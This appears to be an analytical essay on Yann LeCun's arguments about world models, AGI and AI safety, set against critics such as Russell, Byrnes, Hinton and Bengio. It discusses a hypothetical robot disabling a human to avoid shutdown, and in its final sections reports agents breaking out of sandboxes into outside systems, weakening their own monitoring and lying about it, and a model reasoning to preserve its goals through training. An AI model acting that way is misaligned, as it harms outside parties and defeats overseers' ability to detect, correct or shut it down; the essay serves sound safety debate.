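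LeCun thinks the hardest step toward human-level AI is matching the intelligence of a dog. A dog has no language, but it can judge a jump and find its way around an unfamiliar obstacle. Once AI reaches that level, he expects most of the ingredients of human intelligence to be in place. His most optimistic estimate is that a system close to human intelligence, or perhaps to a dog's, is five to ten years away. He said an unforeseen obstacle could push that to 20 years or more.

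Events since the interview have supported this part of his case much better. In Seoul he pointed out that there are still no robots that can do a task without training for it and no level-5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. LeCun would say the teenager can do this because people build their world models over some sixteen years of seeing and moving beforehand.

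Waymo's driverless taxis have not reached level 5, but they appear to be safer than human drivers on average. They give more than half a million rides a week in the cities where they operate. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California barred them from freeways on 11 November after two kinds of incident, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, something few teenagers would try.

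It's less clear that the gap comes from LLMs being the wrong method. Robots have no supply of training data comparable to the internet's text, trials on real machines are slow and sometimes break things, and no program can check a folded shirt as easily as a proof. A shortage of data and reliable ways to score results would produce much the same gap, and engineers might close it without abandoning LLMs.

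Quentin Garrido, one of AMI's own researchers, seems to expect LLMs to be part of the answer. In Seoul on 14 October, he proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which choose movements quickly (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). He cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks. Vision-language-action models are usually LLMs that have also been trained on images and then on producing movements. Brown University (2026), reporting on a lecture there, described LeCun as seeing the LLM approach as essentially a dead end. Garrido's proposal fits better with the milder view that LLMs are one component.

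### Is any intelligence general?

LeCun also rejects other laboratories' goal of building general intelligence. He said in the interview that "general intelligence" makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He calls our impression that we are general an illusion.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on 22 December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the human brain is an approximate Turing machine, which could learn anything a computer can compute if it had enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong conclusion from chess, because although people may play it imperfectly, it is remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering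 could invent it at all.

According to Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of possible functions.

The fraction really is tiny. A function that takes $n$ yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes or no assigns an answer to each of $2^n$ combinations, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections stores 32 bits, the brain holds about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. An arbitrary function of 60 inputs takes 2⁶⁰ bits to write down, or about 10¹⁸, which is hundreds of times what the brain could hold.

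But this is true of every physical system, including any world model AMI could build. Nearly all of those functions are random tables that nobody would want to compute. The count shows that brains aren't universal, which Hassabis had already accepted, but not whether they are general in the everyday sense of being able to learn a very wide range of useful things.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines adds little to his case, because being able to run any program is very different from being able to find the right one. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks it is intelligent.

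LeCun later helped propose a replacement for the term AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), whose co-authors include LeCun and the podcast host Shwartz-Ziv, defines the goal as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. The emphasis on learning is useful because it rewards a system for picking up new skills, not just for having many already. But "anything important that we can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, so the new definition keeps the generality LeCun objected to.

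LeCun and Hassabis agree more than their argument suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis, speaking at Davos in January 2026, called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. According to The Decoder, he said at Google's I/O conference later that year that AGI was possible within five years, or by 2031. LeCun's most optimistic range runs from about 2030 to 2035. They differ far more over how likely the early dates are and how much of today's technology will be part of the system that reaches human-level AI.

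### Agents and proofs since the interview

LeCun said that LLM agents "don't work very well". That was debatable in December 2025 and is now out of date for software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a programming tool with about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's LLM. A job like that involves thousands of dependent steps, and a system that couldn't anticipate the effects of its edits would make little progress.

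The change has been even larger in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, settled a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

These results undermine one of LeCun's reasons for his conclusion, but they don't refute the conclusion itself, since a system could surpass every mathematician and still be unable to load a dishwasher. The approach he dismissed, more training and better reinforcement learning on top of an LLM, has produced discoveries in at least one field that people care about a great deal, so he now has to explain why it wouldn't go further.

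So far, LeCun's conclusion has changed much less than his premises. At the RAISE Summit in July, he repeated that LLMs are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, Dina reported. In Seoul, on the same day he made an exception for mathematics and software, he argued that the next breakthrough won't come from ever-larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). His dismissal of AGI "in a year or two" can't be fully judged until December 2027.

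## Why LeCun thinks AI can be kept safe, and the objections

LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive eventually and is trying to build it, so his confidence about safety doesn't rest on his low opinion of LLMs. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In the December interview he gave three largely independent reasons: machines will have no wish to dominate us; engineers will make AI reliable step by step, as they did with cars and jet engines; and a system of his own design could act only within limits set by its designers.

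### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun starts from the biological claim that humans seek influence over one another because they evolved as a social species. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that baboons, chimpanzees and wolves share this drive, while orangutans lack it despite being almost as smart as we are. He concludes that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. In his view, evolution had to hard-wire that desire, and machines won't develop it unless someone builds it in, which nobody needs to do.

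Orangutans don't support his point as well as he suggests, because adult males often fight each other. But he is surely right that a being can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, and his main critics don't dispute it. They argue that a machine could be dangerous even if it didn't want to dominate anyone. Similarly, people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest to grow palm oil, though hardly any of them wanted to dominate orangutans.

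This objection is called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and protect itself, because it is more likely to reach the goal if it has more resources and isn't switched off.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point to LeCun in a 2019 public exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In Russell's example, a robot's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, with probability $p$, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button for any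 $p$ above zero, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

In LeCun's retelling, a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead, so it acquires an instinct for self-preservation and might kill you "if you get in the way". He answered that the instinct disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people.

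His safeguard works in the toy example. If the designers add a penalty $c$ for pressing the button, the robot gains by pressing it only when $p$ is greater than $c$, and a penalty of 1 rules it out. But the retelling makes the problem look easier than it is, because a rule against hurting people is enough when a person is only in the robot's way. Russell's human can switch the robot off, and the robot can prevent that without hurting her, for instance by locking a door or telling her that all is well. The designers have to anticipate those options too.

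Tony Zador, a neuroscientist arguing on LeCun's side, said an omnipotent robot wouldn't need to kill anybody, because it could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can make the safeguards complete enough, or repair the gaps in time. Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the debate, suspected that it was also about how much risk to tolerate. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can fix the problem, but Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1% was an existential risk.

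### Cars, jet engines and cats

LeCun's second argument is that nobody needs to get the safeguards right the first time. Engineers made jet engines safe by improving the design over decades, not by applying a general theory, and an engine can now run for most of a day while carrying people across an ocean. He expects AI to develop the same way, starting with systems about as powerful as a cat's brain. In his view, a mistake in one of those would be a nuisance, and engineers would correct it before building anything smarter.

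He also cited automatic emergency braking, which he said reduces frontal collisions by 40%. The number is about right, but it is for rear-end crashes, which don't include head-on collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found in 2016 that such systems cut rear-end crashes reported to the police by about 40%.

Researchers could calculate the braking figure because car crashes are common, the police record them, and late braking isn't concealed. The method needs failures like these, and jet engines have had similar advantages. LeCun told Fridman that engine makers have no separate safety group because the whole design is about safety. But regulators make manufacturers prove that an engine can contain a broken fan blade before the engine carries passengers, and independent investigators examine the wreckage after a crash. If AI is like aviation, that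 is quite a good argument for outside regulation.

A more basic objection is that trial and error works only if people can see the errors and survive them. Unlike an engine on a test stand, an AI system that models its testers might behave differently when tested. LeCun answers that AI will improve gradually, with many developers at a similar level, so well-behaved systems can police the bad ones. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting the design slightly wrong would kill us.

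Gradual progress would help a lot, but the cat stage may never come in the form LeCun imagines. He says himself that intelligence isn't a single scale. The AI of 2026 can prove famous theorems and break into computer networks, but it can't move around a kitchen as well as a cat. Developers could easily build systems that have dangerous skills in one area and are still clumsy in most others.

### The robot with a knife

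LeCun grants that people can jailbreak LLMs, which means talking them out of their safety training with a cleverly written prompt. An LLM's refusals are learned tendencies, and some unusual input can usually be found that gets round them. His alternative, objective-driven AI, adds guardrails to the planning search described earlier. In the notation used for LeWorldModel, the planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} C(\hat z_1,\dots,\hat z_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\hat z_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } t$$

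where $C$ is the cost of the task, each $\hat z_t$ is a predicted state, and each $g_i$ is a guardrail that turns negative when a state breaks it.

LeCun's example is a kitchen robot holding a knife near people. Suppose its task is to take the knife across the room quickly, and one guardrail keeps the blade at least 50 cm from anyone. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| Plan | Time | Closest predicted distance | Guardrail |
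|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 2 seconds | 20 cm | broken by 30 cm |
| Go round the person | 4 seconds | 60 cm | met with 10 cm to spare |
| Put the knife down and wait | 12 seconds | no blade in hand | met |

The guardrail forces the planner to go round, although going straight across would take less time. A penalty would be weaker. If the designers only added 0.05 seconds for each centimetre of violation, going straight across would total 3.5 seconds, still less than going round, and the robot would do it.

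This is an advantage over an LLM. If someone asks the robot to wave the knife at a guest, the request changes the task cost but not the guardrail, so the planner finds no permitted plan. LeCun calls such a system safe "by construction".

However, the construction guarantees only that every *predicted* state passes the guardrails *as written*. LeCun was more careful when he told Fridman that there is no "silver bullet" for designing guardrails and no mathematical proof of safety, and that systems would sometimes do unexpected things until engineers corrected them. That position is reasonable, but it makes the third argument depend on the second.

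### What the experiments have found

Researchers have begun to test whether behavior that is safe in a learned model is also safe in the real world. The results are encouraging for hard constraints but rather discouraging for relying on the model to determine what matters.

A guardrail can only use information that the model's representation contains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a safety filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed 85% of the time with the ordinary camera alone. Temperature barely shows in a colour image, so the model had not properly learned that lifting the pan makes it safer.

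Their world model for the wax learned partly by reconstructing images, so this flaw isn't unique to JEPA. But a JEPA is free to drop detail and has no obvious way to do better. The designers, who had to know in advance that temperature mattered, made the model predict infrared images during training, even though the robot would later have only the ordinary camera. The robot then lifted the pan every time, though often earlier than necessary.

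In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice. In over half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the chance of one below 20%. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy compensated by making the filter much more cautious, which cut spills to 14% of trials with a full bottle. But the robot then poured from an empty bottle, which is harmless, only 18% of the time. Caution can therefore make up for a poor representation, but it makes the robot much less useful. A robot that also had a sense of touch spilled just as rarely and poured from the empty bottle 60% of the time.

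The best evidence for LeCun's design is *JEPA-Shield* (2026), in which Kim, Yuceel and colleagues used LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote, to park simulated cars and tractor-trailers from overhead images. They trained one network to convert its predictions into physical movements and another to mark the unsafe areas in view. They then measured the prediction errors on 1,000 recorded drives and drew a margin around each predicted path wide enough to contain the true path about 95% of the time. A plan passes only if everything inside the margin is safe and the vehicle can still stop safely afterwards. In the kitchen example, a 15 cm margin would rule out going round the person, because the blade might come within 45 cm of them.

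The full system parked successfully in 82% to 99% of trials, depending on the setting, and had no violations in 288 trials. When the planner used a learned safety penalty instead, 12.5% to 41.7% of trials were unsafe. This strongly supports LeCun's view that safety should be a constraint on the plan. It is weaker support for planning purely in representations, because the system had to translate them back into positions and angles, using labelled data, before it could check anything.

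Zero violations in 288 trials is also compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%, which would be far too high for a household robot with a knife. The mathematical guarantee is looser still, allowing up to a 5% chance of failure for a plan. It assumes that the plan resembles the recorded drives and that the obstacles stand still and appear correctly on the map. It doesn't cover all the candidates the planner evaluates before reaching that plan.

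This last gap matters because a planner searches for plans that look good, and some will look good only because the model is wrong about them. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested for this and found that, for every planner, the predicted outcome was better than the actual one. The difference grew when the planners looked further ahead. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling didn't overestimate its results more than one that used sampling alone, so a more powerful search doesn't necessarily exploit the model's errors more. This is mildly reassuring, but the test used simple simulated navigation and had no comparison without optimisation.

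### Guardrails for harder kinds of harm

Guardrails based on distance or temperature are easy to write down, but LeCun also wants ones such as "obey humans", with an exception for orders that would hurt other people, and nobody has a formula for those. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that planning can fail even with accurate predictions, because simulating the listed constraints can't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. Letting users add guardrails later has limits too. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the robot an image of what to avoid, but only if the world model saw that image in training.

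The most detailed critique is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes. It criticizes LeCun's 2022 blueprint, in which a fixed "intrinsic cost" module gives the machine its basic drives. LeCun suggested equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as taking pleasure in human joy and praise.

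Byrnes objected that the first group leads directly to instrumental convergence, because a machine designed to avoid a low battery has a reason to prevent people from interfering with its recharging. For the social drives, he guessed that engineers would have people score videos for signs of joy and praise, then train a network to imitate the scores. A planner that maximises this network's output might keep people on a heroin drip, since they would be happy and grateful, or it might find odd images that get a high score for no good reason. The planner would actively seek out the network's errors, which are likely to be largest in situations unlike the training data, and a very inventive machine would create such situations.

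LeCun doesn't appear to have answered Byrnes directly. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply by another researcher, proposed adding a module to detect when selfish drives were dominating a plan and make the system reconsider. Its author admitted that the result wouldn't be provably safe, and Byrnes answered that he didn't have even a vague idea of what code to write.

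Byrnes's criticism is much weaker against the knife robot, whose guardrail is a measured distance, than against a machine that does original science. It also applies better to the drives in the 2022 paper than to the hard constraints LeCun now emphasises. But LeCun hasn't said how to turn "obey humans" into a constraint without training a network to judge obedience, and the planner would then be searching for actions that the network wrongly judges to be obedient.

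LeCun's statements about who can change the machine's objective are also in tension. In his 2022 paper, he says the cost module must be immutable, even to outside modification, so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. In 2019 he said that only incompetent designers would leave out a way to add new terms to the objective when problems came up. The sensible way to combine these is a module that only engineers can change. But a machine pursuing its current objective has a reason to stop engineers from changing it, just as Russell argues that it has a reason to stop them from switching it off.

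### Hinton and Bengio

The hosts asked LeCun about the two researchers who shared the Turing Award with him, both of whom are deeply worried about AI. At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He suggested building in something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years. Hinton and LeCun agree that designers should build in concern for people, but disagree about how AI will behave by default and how hard that will be to change.

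Bengio proposes nearly the opposite of LeCun, who wants a system that does nothing except pursue goals under constraints. In Delhi in February 2026, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives, according to an article quoted in the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

LeCun's and Bengio's designs overlap. Without the planner, LeCun's world model is a predictor with no goal. Bengio has proposed using such a predictor as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's actions would cause harm and blocks the risky ones. The main difference is that LeCun attaches a planner and expects the guardrails to hold, while Bengio would rather leave the planner out for as long as possible.

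### The agents that got out

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and in July agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents and that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed".

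The incidents fit LeCun's claim about domination, since nothing suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Better sandboxes would presumably have stopped many of them. But if the agents were only doing what they had been asked, they broke into other people's systems as a means to an ordinary end. Omohundro and Russell predicted this, and it makes LeCun's defence of the agents close to a statement of instrumental convergence.

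It also undercuts his reply to Russell. In 2019 he thought only unbelievably stupid designers would build powerful machines without proper safeguards, but in 2026, by his own account, some of the world's best-funded engineers did roughly that.

On 20 October, after LeCun's interview, OpenAI described two more cases that are harder to explain by bad sandboxes. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it. As far as is known, nobody had asked it to. OpenAI said this behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

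The record partly supports the engineering argument. Nobody died, OpenAI published the failures, and engineers can learn from them, which is how LeCun says progress should work. But Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government didn't hear about the June breach until September. An agent that weakens its own monitoring also makes errors harder to detect, and engineers have to detect errors before they can learn from them.

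Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, described a related problem on 15 October in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3, a Chinese LLM, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would change future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, which is about the most benign form of this behaviour. Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals. The model may be echoing discussions of AI in its training text, but the behaviour would still make the model harder to correct by further training, and LeCun's method relies on correcting faults.

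None of these systems was objective-driven in LeCun's sense, so the incidents can't refute his design. He can fairly cite them as a reason to replace LLMs, which he told Fridman "are not controllable". But that view seems inconsistent with his having no concerns about LLM agents already in wide use, and with his remark in Seoul, reported by 박, that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers.

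The incidents do bear on one condition of his guarantee, that the machine can act only through the planner. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that guarantees of this kind depend on continuous enforcement as well as a valid model of the world. A robot's guardrails are software on a computer that is probably networked, and their designers would have to protect them from outsiders and from the robot's own actions. A sandbox is an attempt to enforce limits on an LLM agent in the same way, and OpenAI's did not fully contain its agent.
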